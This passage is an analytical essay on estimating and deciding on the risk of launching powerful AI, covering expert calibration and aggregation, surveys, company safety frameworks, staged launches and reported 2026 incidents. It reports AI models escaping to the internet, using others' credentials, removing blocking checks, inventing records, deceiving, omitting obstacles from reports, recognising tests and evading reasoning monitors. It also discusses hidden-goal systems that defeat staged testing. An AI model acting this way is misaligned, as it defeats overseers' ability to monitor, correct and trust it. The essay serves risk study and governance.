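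The developer who is 98 percent confident should ask experts and forecasters a question that covers the same authority, safeguards, outcomes and period as the earlier written claim.

Having experts first answer in private keeps them from simply following the most senior person, which matters when that person wants to launch. Reading each other's reasons then helps when one expert knows of a fault that the others have missed, but it does not always bring agreement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study in which 272 experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk that worried them most for the next five years. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27 percent of the lists.

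### Checking the experts

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise at every other level. Calibration is easy to check at 70 percent but very slow to check near 100 percent. By the rule of three, used earlier to work out how many tests a system must pass without a failure, an expert who claims to be right 98 percent of the time needs about 150 settled judgements without an error to support the claim, and one who claims 99.9 percent needs about 3,000.

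Even someone who is right 99.9 percent of the time has only a 5 percent chance of passing that test, which requires 3,000 judgements without a mistake. A test that allows some mistakes and reliably distinguishes 99.9 percent accuracy from 99.8 percent requires about 16,000 judgements. An expert who made 100 checkable predictions a year would take 160 years to make that many.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts using much shorter tests. Each expert answers perhaps 20 questions about quantities that the organiser knows and the expert does not. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true answer 90 percent of the time. If the expert is well calibrated, about two of the 20 true answers will fall outside the ranges. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least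 as badly by chance.

If two answers fall outside the ranges, one above and one below, and the rest split evenly above and below the middle estimates, the calibration score is 1. With six outside, split in the same way, the score is 0.10, and with ten it is 0.0001. Cooke multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the ranges are, so that experts gain nothing by giving ranges so wide that they are sure to contain the answer. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cutoff gets no weight.

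Weighting experts by their past accuracy requires test questions close to the real one, and no past launch can supply them. The organiser could instead ask about the most similar events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as how often a company's next model will break out of its test environment. People who have repeatedly predicted such results well deserve more weight, although any inference from a test environment to a launch is still a guess.

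*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where twenty-two specialists discussed these difficulties. Few people understand both AI and the particular danger, and experts struggle to give informed answers when they have no data to start from. Researchers usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but these models exist to prevent the events that would validate them. The participants suggested validating parts of a model instead, for example by using a controlled trial to check its estimate of how much an AI helps novice hackers.

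### Combining the answers

Suppose five experts follow these steps for the developer's system and estimate the risk at 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 30 percent. The average estimate is 8.5 percent.

Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*). The organiser multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

(0.001001 × 0.005025 × 0.02041 × 0.1111 × 0.4286)^(1/5) ≈ 0.0218.

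Converting the odds back to a probability gives 0.0218/1.0218, or 2.1 percent. The risk ceiling for a developer who can wait was about 7 percent when the developer counted ordinary deaths and safety improved by 10 percent a year. The developer should therefore launch now if the estimate is 2.1 percent but wait about two years if it is 8.5 percent, even though both estimates come from the same five experts' answers.

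| Estimates the organiser combines | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.5, 2, 10 and 30 percent | 8.5% | 2.1% |
| The same, but the lowest is one in a million | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| The same, but the highest is 90 percent | 20.5% | 3.8% |
| Without the lowest and the highest | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| Without the two lowest | 14% | 9.0% |
| Without the two highest | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The average is right for someone who thinks that one of the five experts has the correct picture but cannot tell which. Each expert then has a one in five chance of being right, so the overall risk is the sum of one fifth of each estimate. The most worried expert's estimate contributes 6 percentage points, so the average would be 6 percent even if the other four experts put the risk at zero.

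The geometric mean suits experts who have all seen the same evidence and differ only through random error that is as likely to multiply the odds by ten as to divide them by ten. It also handles new evidence consistently. If a test result halves every expert's odds, it halves their geometric mean, but it does not exactly halve the odds implied by the average of their probabilities. However, a single very low estimate can pull the geometric mean far down, and an estimate of zero makes it zero.

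Neither method is right if the experts have separate evidence. Suppose all five began at 10 percent, and each then saw a different, independent test that lowered their estimate to 5 percent. Both methods give 5 percent. Someone who had seen all five tests would multiply their effects and arrive at about 0.3 percent.

The average seems better suited to disagreements about AI catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, that researchers followed up a large forecasting tournament and traced many of its disagreements to differences in worldview that extend well beyond AI. Such disagreements are not random errors around a shared answer. But the average also lets one person with an extreme view dominate, as the 20.5 percent in the table shows, so an organiser has good reason to test the experts first. If the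 two extreme experts failed Cooke's test and the other three had equal weight, the two methods would give closer results, 4.2 and 2.2 percent.

### Breaking the question into parts

Experts usually find smaller or more familiar questions easier to judge than the chance of catastrophe itself. One approach starts from reference classes, which are groups of past events similar to the one in question. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman AI and calculated both kinds of mean within each. The figures below are chances of extinction, or of the nearest equivalent in each class, such as a serious product defect.

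| Reference class | Weighted average | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species that die out when a far more intelligent one appears | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Products with a serious defect | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Other dangers that people say could end humanity | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The row on inventions shows how much such figures can depend on an assumption. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero. Freitas-Groff uses a standard prior under which, if *n* inventions have not caused extinction, the next has a probability of 0.5/(*n* + 1) of doing so. Counting seven threatening inventions in history gives about 6 percent, and counting 81 gives 0.6 percent. A different standard prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, would nearly double both figures.

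The reference classes give a chance of extinction from AI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. Estimates of the share of humanity's resources that AI might come to control range from 5 to 60 percent. Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise. Critics of the approach complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering the comparison that suits it. He answers that the exercise still shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who gives more weight to what humans did to other species should be more worried.

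Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways in which humanity might survive. They describe four:

- *Technical plateau*: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- *Cultural plateau*: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- *Alignment*: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals prevent them from destroying humanity.
- *Oversight*: people reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of doing so.

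Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of their conditional chances of failure. If each story has a 50 percent chance of success given that the earlier ones failed, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. Small disagreements about each story grow quickly when multiplied. An optimist who gives each story a 90 percent chance of success and a pessimist who gives each 10 percent differ ninefold on every story, but their estimates of destruction differ 6,561-fold.

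The paper uses the method to challenge people who think the risk is negligible. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance must still give alignment and oversight together more than a 75 percent chance of working if neither plateau happens, to keep the total risk under 5 percent. Each story has its own difficulty. A lasting ban, for example, would need every country to agree, although each could profit from breaking it.

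A developer about to launch can rule out the two plateau stories, because the powerful system already exists. Oversight cannot help either, because nobody can correct the system after the launch. The table recalculates the risk for the paper's five imaginary people as these stories are ruled out.

| Imaginary person | AI in general | Once a powerful system exists | Once oversight cannot help |
|---|---|---|---|
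| Strong optimist | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Moderate optimist | 6.25% | 25% | 50% |
| Believer in alignment | 22% | 30% | 50% |
| Believer in a ban | 48% | 72% | 80% |
| Pessimist | 66% | 81% | 90% |

Even the strong optimist arrives at 10 percent, five times the developer's 2 percent. These figures are illustrative and cover all powerful AI over a few thousand years, so a developer with good evidence about its own system could reasonably arrive at a lower one. But a person can be optimistic about AI in general mainly because they expect progress to stall or governments to step in, and neither is a reason to think a launch is safe.

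The answer also depends on how many stories are on the list. Cappelen and colleagues mention that one could add a category for other ways to survive. Giving that category a 50 percent chance would halve the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent.

### What researchers and forecasters have said

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In December 2024, it sent the newest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and it analyzed 1,580 of the replies. The results came out in September 2026. The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent a year earlier, and the mean was 18 percent.

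The researchers disagreed. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them gave 1 percent or less and another quarter gave 25 percent or more. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the relevant venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings.

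Estimates can depend more on who answers than on how the question is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event on AI risk at Harvard almost the same question and found a mean of 50.5 percent. Most of those people had presumably come because the subject worried them.

In late 2022, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events, spent months in a tournament on existential risk, where they could earn money for persuading one another. Nobody could be paid after human extinction for having predicted it, so the organisers rewarded forecasters for predicting the other participants' answers. The median AI specialist still put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. The organisers reported that few people changed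 their minds.

The same organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, now runs a continuing panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 on the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert puts it at 1 percent by 2030 and 10 percent by 2100, and expects AI to account for about two-thirds of the total risk of a catastrophe on this scale.

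The psychologist Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' question to 241 language models from 33 developers, asking each model five times at each of its reasoning settings. The median estimate was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models' estimates ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. For human researchers in 2023, the same range was 0 to 70 percent. Estimates were higher for more expensive models, rising from about 7 percent for the cheapest to 13 percent for the most expensive, but hardly changed with more reasoning.

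The models' agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks. Eighteen percent of their explanations referred to experts, forecasters or published polls, and Kauk thinks the models probably echo what people have written. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging 241 models would reduce the error no more than averaging two independent ones. Jackson and colleagues add that a capable model asked to assess AI risk might recognise the exercise and answer strategically.

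| Who answered | Outcome and period | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Over 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | 10% |
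| 241 language models, November 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 10% |

All these figures concern AI in general, not one system at launch, and converting one into the other requires further assumptions. Suppose the true risk from AI in general is 10 percent. If humanity will make 35 similar launches with independent risks, each carries a risk of about 0.3 percent. If there will be at most one launch, with an even chance that it happens, that launch carries a risk of 20 percent. The survey figure is consistent with both, so the developer cannot use it to confirm or refute its own 2 percent estimate.

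Individual estimates from people at AI companies vary in the same way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent but gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if governments and companies do nothing to slow down. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton calling 10 percent within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he also said that nobody knows how to estimate it.

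### Are such numbers worth having?

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probabilities like these are far too unreliable to guide public policy. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A car insurer can use records of similar drivers, but no past event resembles human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they understand the physics and have seen thousands of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI might escape control. The third way is personal judgement, but in the 2022 tournament the estimates of well-informed people differed by a factor of at least 100.

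A good track record would not be enough to decide which forecaster to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the exact probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 percent, even for events that are far less likely. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with known outcomes under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk without anyone being able to detect it from their track record.

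They also suspect that published figures are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules give an infinite penalty to a forecaster who calls an event impossible if it then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to choose the higher end of a range.

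Much of this is convincing, but when dangers are rare, track records make it hard to identify bad forecasters as well as good ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.1 percent to each of a group of dangers whose true probability is 2 percent. After 35 such forecasts, there is still about an even chance that none of the dangers has occurred and the forecaster's record is perfect. A developer that has always been right about unlikely dangers may have faced too few of them to reveal its errors.

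A developer that refuses to give a number still acts on an implied estimate. If its risk ceiling is 1 percent and it launches, it is acting as if the risk were below 1 percent. This answers only part of the objection, because it does not make anyone's estimate reliable.

Even a wide range of estimates can help decide whether to launch. The five experts' estimates run from 0.1 to 30 percent. If the highest acceptable risk is 33 percent, as in Bostrom's case of 20 extra years of life, the launch is acceptable on every expert's estimate. With a ceiling of 1 in 10,000, all five estimates are too high. The disagreement matters only for ceilings in between. Jackson and colleagues add that two models may give very different totals and still show that the same safety measure would reduce the risk most.

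Narayanan and Kapoor direct their objection at governments and accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They argue that a state should not restrict people because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. But a launch is private only in the sense that a company decides on it. If a disputed estimate of high risk does not entitle a state to ban a product, it is hard to see why an equally disputed estimate of low risk would entitle a company to endanger 8.2 billion people.

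### Who makes the estimate

The people who know a system best usually work for the company that wants to launch it. Their salaries and shares give them a reason to find it safe, but a reputation for building something dangerously powerful may also attract investors. The Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews with 12 current and former employees of AI companies. One of them, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

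Critics of the companies have interests and loyalties too. Palisade Research, the non-profit that published the interviews, found interviewees through its own contacts and says members of safety teams are overrepresented. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that giving a high estimate has become a way for people who work on AI safety to show commitment.

An organiser can change the result by choosing the panel, without anyone lying. In the example with five experts, leaving out the two most worried lowers the average from 8.5 to 0.9 percent, just under a ceiling of 1 percent. Leaving out the two least worried raises it to 14 percent. The developer should therefore let someone with no stake in the launch choose the experts, and should publish every estimate as well as the combined figure. Participants in the workshop on risk models similarly recommended that no organisation both provide services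 to a developer and later audit it.

In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a very powerful AI. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90 percent. The name refers to Arthur Compton's limit for the first nuclear test. Tegmark said it was not enough for companies to feel good about a system, and he hoped that if several of them published their calculations, governments would find the political will to agree on safety rules.

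He and his students also showed what part of such a calculation might look like by having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in simple games and measuring how often the supervisor succeeded. They rated the systems' strength on a scale like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about one point in 11 games. At that gap, supervision succeeded less than 52 percent of the time even in the most favourable game. Unlike a bare opinion, these measurements can be repeated by other people. But experts must still judge how the results carry over from a game to a real attempt to take control, and how much to correct for an error in the argument.

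Companies would also have to calculate the constant for the same period and the same range of systems before anyone could compare their figures.

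## Turning the estimate into a decision

After estimating the risk, a developer has to compare the estimate with a risk ceiling and act on the result. The ceilings calculated earlier range from almost zero to 97 percent, depending on whose lives count and what the alternative is. A developer that sees its estimate before choosing a ceiling can therefore nearly always find an argument for a ceiling just above the estimate.

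### The procedure

The developer can guard against this by taking the steps in a fixed order:

1. Write down the ceiling and the reasons for it before anyone estimates the risk.
2. Write down the exact claim to assess, including the system's authority, the safeguards and the period.
3. Have people with no stake in the launch make the estimate or check it.
4. State the estimate as a range that allows for argument error.
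5. Follow a rule, agreed at the start, for what to do if the range lies below the ceiling, above it or across it.

The developer should state how many launches the ceiling covers. Suppose the developer adopts Aaronson's 2 percent for AI development as a whole and expects 20 launches with separate risks. Each launch may then carry a risk of about 0.1 percent. A developer who is 98 percent confident that a launch is safe would be accepting a 2 percent risk, which is 20 times that limit.

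For a government AI project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for a system. Technical staff and leaders could both call an emergency pause. An employee who disagreed with a decision could anonymously have someone else argue their case. Staff would also have to report dangerous abilities well before they reached the level that halts work. A company with a risk ceiling of 0.1 percent could add a similar buffer by requiring a full review at 0.05 percent.

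The developer's estimate of 2 percent came from its safety case. Allowing for a flaw in the case raised it to 3.4 percent in the earlier example, and the five experts' estimates averaged 8.5 percent. A fair range is therefore about 2 to 8.5 percent. The disagreement doesn't affect the decision if the ceiling is 0.1 percent or 33 percent, because both are outside that range, but it does if the ceiling is 7 percent, because some of the estimates are below 7 percent and others are above it.

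A developer that has to decide today needs a single overall probability, and it isn't entitled to pick whichever end of the range it prefers. The range shows whether more work could change the decision. If the range crosses the ceiling, the rule might require three months of work on the experts' biggest disagreement, followed by a decision based on the average of their new estimates. Without a deadline, either side could get its way by prolonging the work.

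The burden of proof should normally fall on whoever wants to launch, because people cannot undo a mistaken launch the way they can end a mistaken delay. The main objection is that people die during the delay. If a successful launch would prevent all ordinary deaths at once, waiting three months would mean about 15.5 million deaths, the same number expected from a 0.19 percent risk of killing everyone. The inquiry is worth the delay if the developer expects it to lower the risk by more than 0.19 percentage points, about a tenth of the 2 percent risk. Waiting thirty years would mean as many deaths as expected from a 23 percent risk, so on the person-affecting view the burden of proof cannot justify an open-ended delay.

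### Evidence that could lower 2 percent to 0.1 percent

At 98 percent confidence, the odds that the system is safe are 0.98/0.02, or 49 to 1. A ceiling of 0.1 percent requires odds of 0.999/0.001, or 999 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the system is safe, divided by the probability of seeing it if the system is unsafe. The developer therefore needs a ratio of

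999 / 49 = 20.4.

The evidence must be about 20 times more likely if the system is safe than if it is not. It must also be new, since the 2 percent estimate already reflects the earlier tests.

| Present confidence | Ratio needed for a 1% ceiling | For 0.1% | For 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5.2 | 53 | 526 |
| 98% | 2.0 | 20 | 204 |
| 99% | None | 10 | 101 |

If every safe system passes a new test, no more than 4.9 percent of unsafe ones can be allowed to pass. If false alarms reduce the share of safe systems that pass to 80 percent, the limit for unsafe ones falls to 3.9 percent.

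To measure how often its auditors miss faults, the developer could deliberately train flawed systems and mix them with sound ones, without telling the auditors which are which. If the auditors caught 60 out of 60 flawed systems, the developer could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 4.9 percent of systems like those. But faults that arise in ordinary training, in a more capable system, may be harder to find than planted ones.

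Several weaker tests can together reach a ratio of 20. Three are just enough if they are independent and each catches 64 percent of unsafe systems. But if one unsafe system in five recognises and passes every test, the combined ratio cannot exceed 5, and the risk cannot fall below about 0.4 percent.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a method that might find better-hidden faults. AI auditors use a large amount of computing power to look for ways a model might misbehave. They change the task or its setting, watch the response and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing records to replace lost data. Because the auditors adapt, a clean result from them is stronger evidence than one from a fixed list of tests, though OpenAI does not report what share of faults they miss.

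OpenAI also has some evidence that tests remain informative when models reason about them. Models that often reasoned about the test respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores tended to behave better in real use. This supports using tests to compare models, but a developer cannot derive a likelihood ratio of 20 from a ranking of models.

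The estimated ratio may be wrong. Suppose the developer thinks its new tests have a ratio of 20.4, but there is a 10 percent chance that every unsafe system would pass them. The probability that an unsafe system passes is then 0.9 × 0.049 + 0.1, or 14.4 percent. This reduces the ratio to about 7, so a clean result lowers the risk only to 0.29 percent, almost three times the ceiling.

A test this strong must also have a real chance of finding that the system is unsafe. If the developer starts from a 2 percent risk that it is, they should expect a 1.9 percent chance that the test will expose the problem. A developer who is certain of a clean result before the test begins will learn nothing from getting one.

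### Choices other than a full launch

Waiting lowers the risk only if someone uses the time to make the system safer. At the earlier rate of 10 percent a year, safety work would take 30 years to cut the risk from 2 percent to 0.1 percent.

Giving the system narrower authority can work much sooner. If there is a 2 percent chance that its goals are dangerous and a 5 percent chance that the controls would fail to stop it, the combined risk is

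0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1 percent.

Controls that stop 19 out of 20 dangerous systems therefore reduce the risk about as much as evidence with a ratio of 20, but only for as long as the controls last. A system that proposes medicines for people to test might bring much of the medical benefit without ever having the power to spend money or direct other AI systems.

OpenAI has built one such control, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Its "Control Room" can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. The company built the control into the computing system that runs the models, so each research project does not need its own off switch. This would help against a system still running on OpenAI's computers, but not against a copy that has escaped to someone else's.

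The developer should abandon a design if even the best realistic test results would leave the risk above the ceiling. In the example where one unsafe system in five passes every test, a perfect record still leaves a 0.4 percent risk. More tests of the same kind would waste time, and the developer would do better to look for a design whose goals people can examine by other means. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a government project should be prepared from the beginning to give up the goal of building advanced AI quickly if the evidence shows that it cannot do so safely.

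### When a staged launch lowers the risk

A staged launch increases the system's authority step by step and lets people go back if something goes wrong. It lowers the risk when a dangerous system's faults show up before the irreversible step. Suppose there are five reversible stages, and each has an even chance of exposing a fault that earlier stages missed. One dangerous system in 32 would then get through, and the developer's risk would fall from 2 percent to about 0.06 percent.

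That calculation does not apply to a system that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. Such a system passes every stage, so the developer reaches the last step with the same risk as before. The table shows the result when some dangerous systems behave this way.

| Share of dangerous systems that wait until the last step | Risk after five clean stages |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06% |
| 5% | 0.16% |
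| 50% | 1.0% |
| All | 2% |

To get below 0.1 percent, the developer must believe that fewer than about 2 percent of dangerous systems would wait. That belief is about how training shapes goals, and the stages cannot test it.

The stages carry some risk too. If a dangerous system has a 1 percent chance of escaping permanently at each stage, five stages add about 0.04 percentage points. This added risk uses up the rest of the 0.1 percent even if no system waits.

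A stage is reversible only if people can still stop the system, repair what it has done and manage without it. A stage could become irreversible even if the company keeps an off switch, for instance once hospitals and power stations can no longer operate without the system.

Safeguards also limit what a developer can learn from each stage. OpenAI notes that when a safeguard blocks an action, researchers learn less about how the model would have behaved without it. It adds that researchers may have to watch for a long time to see a rare failure. If a developer keeps strict controls through five stages and removes them at the sixth, it will have learned little from the first five about how the model will behave in the sixth.

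Anthropic plans to try a short observation period of this kind. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days for such work, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. If a dangerous fault shows itself on average once in 30 days of use, the chance of seeing it is

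1 − e^(−*t*/30),

where *t* is the number of days. That comes to 37 percent after 14 days, 86 percent after 60 and 95 percent after 90. Ninety clean days would therefore give a ratio of about 20, almost exactly what the developer needs, while 14 would give only 1.6. Running many copies at once would shorten the wait, but no waiting period would expose a system that hides its goals.

### What developers' rules require

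Most large AI developers have published safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these frameworks share. A typical condition is that a dangerous ability appears before the company has suitable protection against it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 percent.

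None of the 12 developers combined a probability with a severity to state how much risk it would accept, and none explained how it had set its limits. Some did define the harm they wanted to avoid.

| Developer, in the 2025 evaluation | Harm it wants to avoid | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
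| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from misuse for certain kinds of attack | Not stated |
| Meta | A list of catastrophic outcomes in each area of risk | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", which it does not define | Not stated |

Loss of control was an especially weak point. xAI did not set a risk tolerance for it, and Google DeepMind said its misalignment thresholds were exploratory and had no acceptance criteria. Stelling and colleagues looked for protective measures across the 12 companies and mostly found open research directions.

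The frameworks rely instead on capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Meeting the threshold requires OpenAI to add stronger safeguards but does not forbid a release.

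Capability thresholds are useful because a company can test for them. To turn one into a risk ceiling, the company must also show that its safeguards keep the remaining risk acceptable at that level of capability. Stelling and colleagues found no developer that had justified this in advance. They also found no measurable limits for safeguards, such as requiring that fewer than 1 percent of jailbreak attempts (prompts meant to get a model to ignore its restrictions) succeed. Meeting even that limit would show how well the safeguards perform in tests but would not establish the probability of catastrophe.

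OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main safety policy, requires the company to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks of a model with high capabilities before deploying it. For a model at the Critical level, the requirement also applies during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The leaders who decide therefore have a stake in the release, and nobody outside the company can tell what level of risk counts as "sufficiently minimized".

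### What governments require

OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. OpenAI warns that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so a judgement under one may not apply to the other.

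The EU code asks developers to estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that specialists disagree on what they are. Two companies could therefore follow the code and reach very different estimates for similar systems.

California requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from internal use. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Such a law can discourage precision, because a court can more easily judge whether a company exceeded a 0.1 percent ceiling than whether its safeguards were "appropriate".

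Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* describes Amodei's proposal for binding rules that would require testing by government agencies or licensed outside organisations. Regulators could block internal training and deployment, as well as commercial releases, if the risk was unacceptable. People without shares in the company would then make the decision, but they would still need a figure or some other definite test of what is unacceptable.

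For now, outside checks depend mainly on the companies' consent. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the work, their staff may see unfinished versions of models, training data, source code and monitoring systems. Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside models during training. thezvi considers all four good choices, but thinks the arrangement falls short of an earlier pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. These evaluators can improve the estimate, but OpenAI still sets the maximum acceptable risk and decides whether to launch.

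### Launch decisions and pauses of 2026

The AI companies' decisions in 2026 show which standards they apply under pressure. But those decisions mostly concerned systems that people could still correct, so they were not launches in the sense used here.

On 20 September, a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a fault in network settings to get limited internet access. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. In its November account, OpenAI says it now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the system that contains them. The standard in this case was whether containment held. This incident prompted the pause, but a developer cannot count on such a warning before an irreversible launch.

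A week after the escape, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work to users (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI evidently applied this bar even though it meant giving up a planned release.

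OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). OpenAI's own assessment, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. thezvi argues that similar scores mean safety is getting worse if models are getting better at recognising tests.

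GPT-6.2 may well have met a standard that GPT-6.1 failed, since OpenAI also strengthened its safeguards between the two. OpenAI may instead have changed the standard. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without a published figure for acceptable failures.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September with its misalignment risk still rated "low", a rating with no number attached. Although the rating did not require a delay, Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the delay, the company had raised its standards, and it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

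Anthropic is using the time for safety work. Mathur reports that it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Sambad English adds that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited the internal use of one. These decisions all depended on whether the company's leaders were satisfied. That standard let them act early, but it would also let them stop waiting without meeting any measurable target.

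On the same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, as a way to keep humanity in control. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. The proposal does say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. GPT-6.2 evaded some monitors, which suggests that companies may need to settle the details soon.

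### How the procedure fails

A developer under pressure can change its ceiling on acceptable risk. The change may be justified, because new evidence about the system's benefits or the danger of waiting affects how much risk is acceptable. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began to revise its framework in August, as Astra neared the Critical threshold. The new monitoring adds about 20 percent to computing costs, which suggests that OpenAI is tightening its rules rather than weakening them. Stelling and colleagues found other cases in which companies had weakened their commitments without a clear explanation. A developer can help others tell a justified change from a weakened commitment by publishing the old ceiling, the new one and the reason for the change, and by not applying the new ceiling to the system that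 prompted it.

The ceiling on risk can also rise without anyone deciding to raise it. Some developers judge a model's risk by comparing it with competitors' models, and others compare each model with the previous one. If each model may be up to 20 percent riskier than the last, a risk of 0.1 percent can grow to about 2 percent after 17 models, even though each increase looks small.

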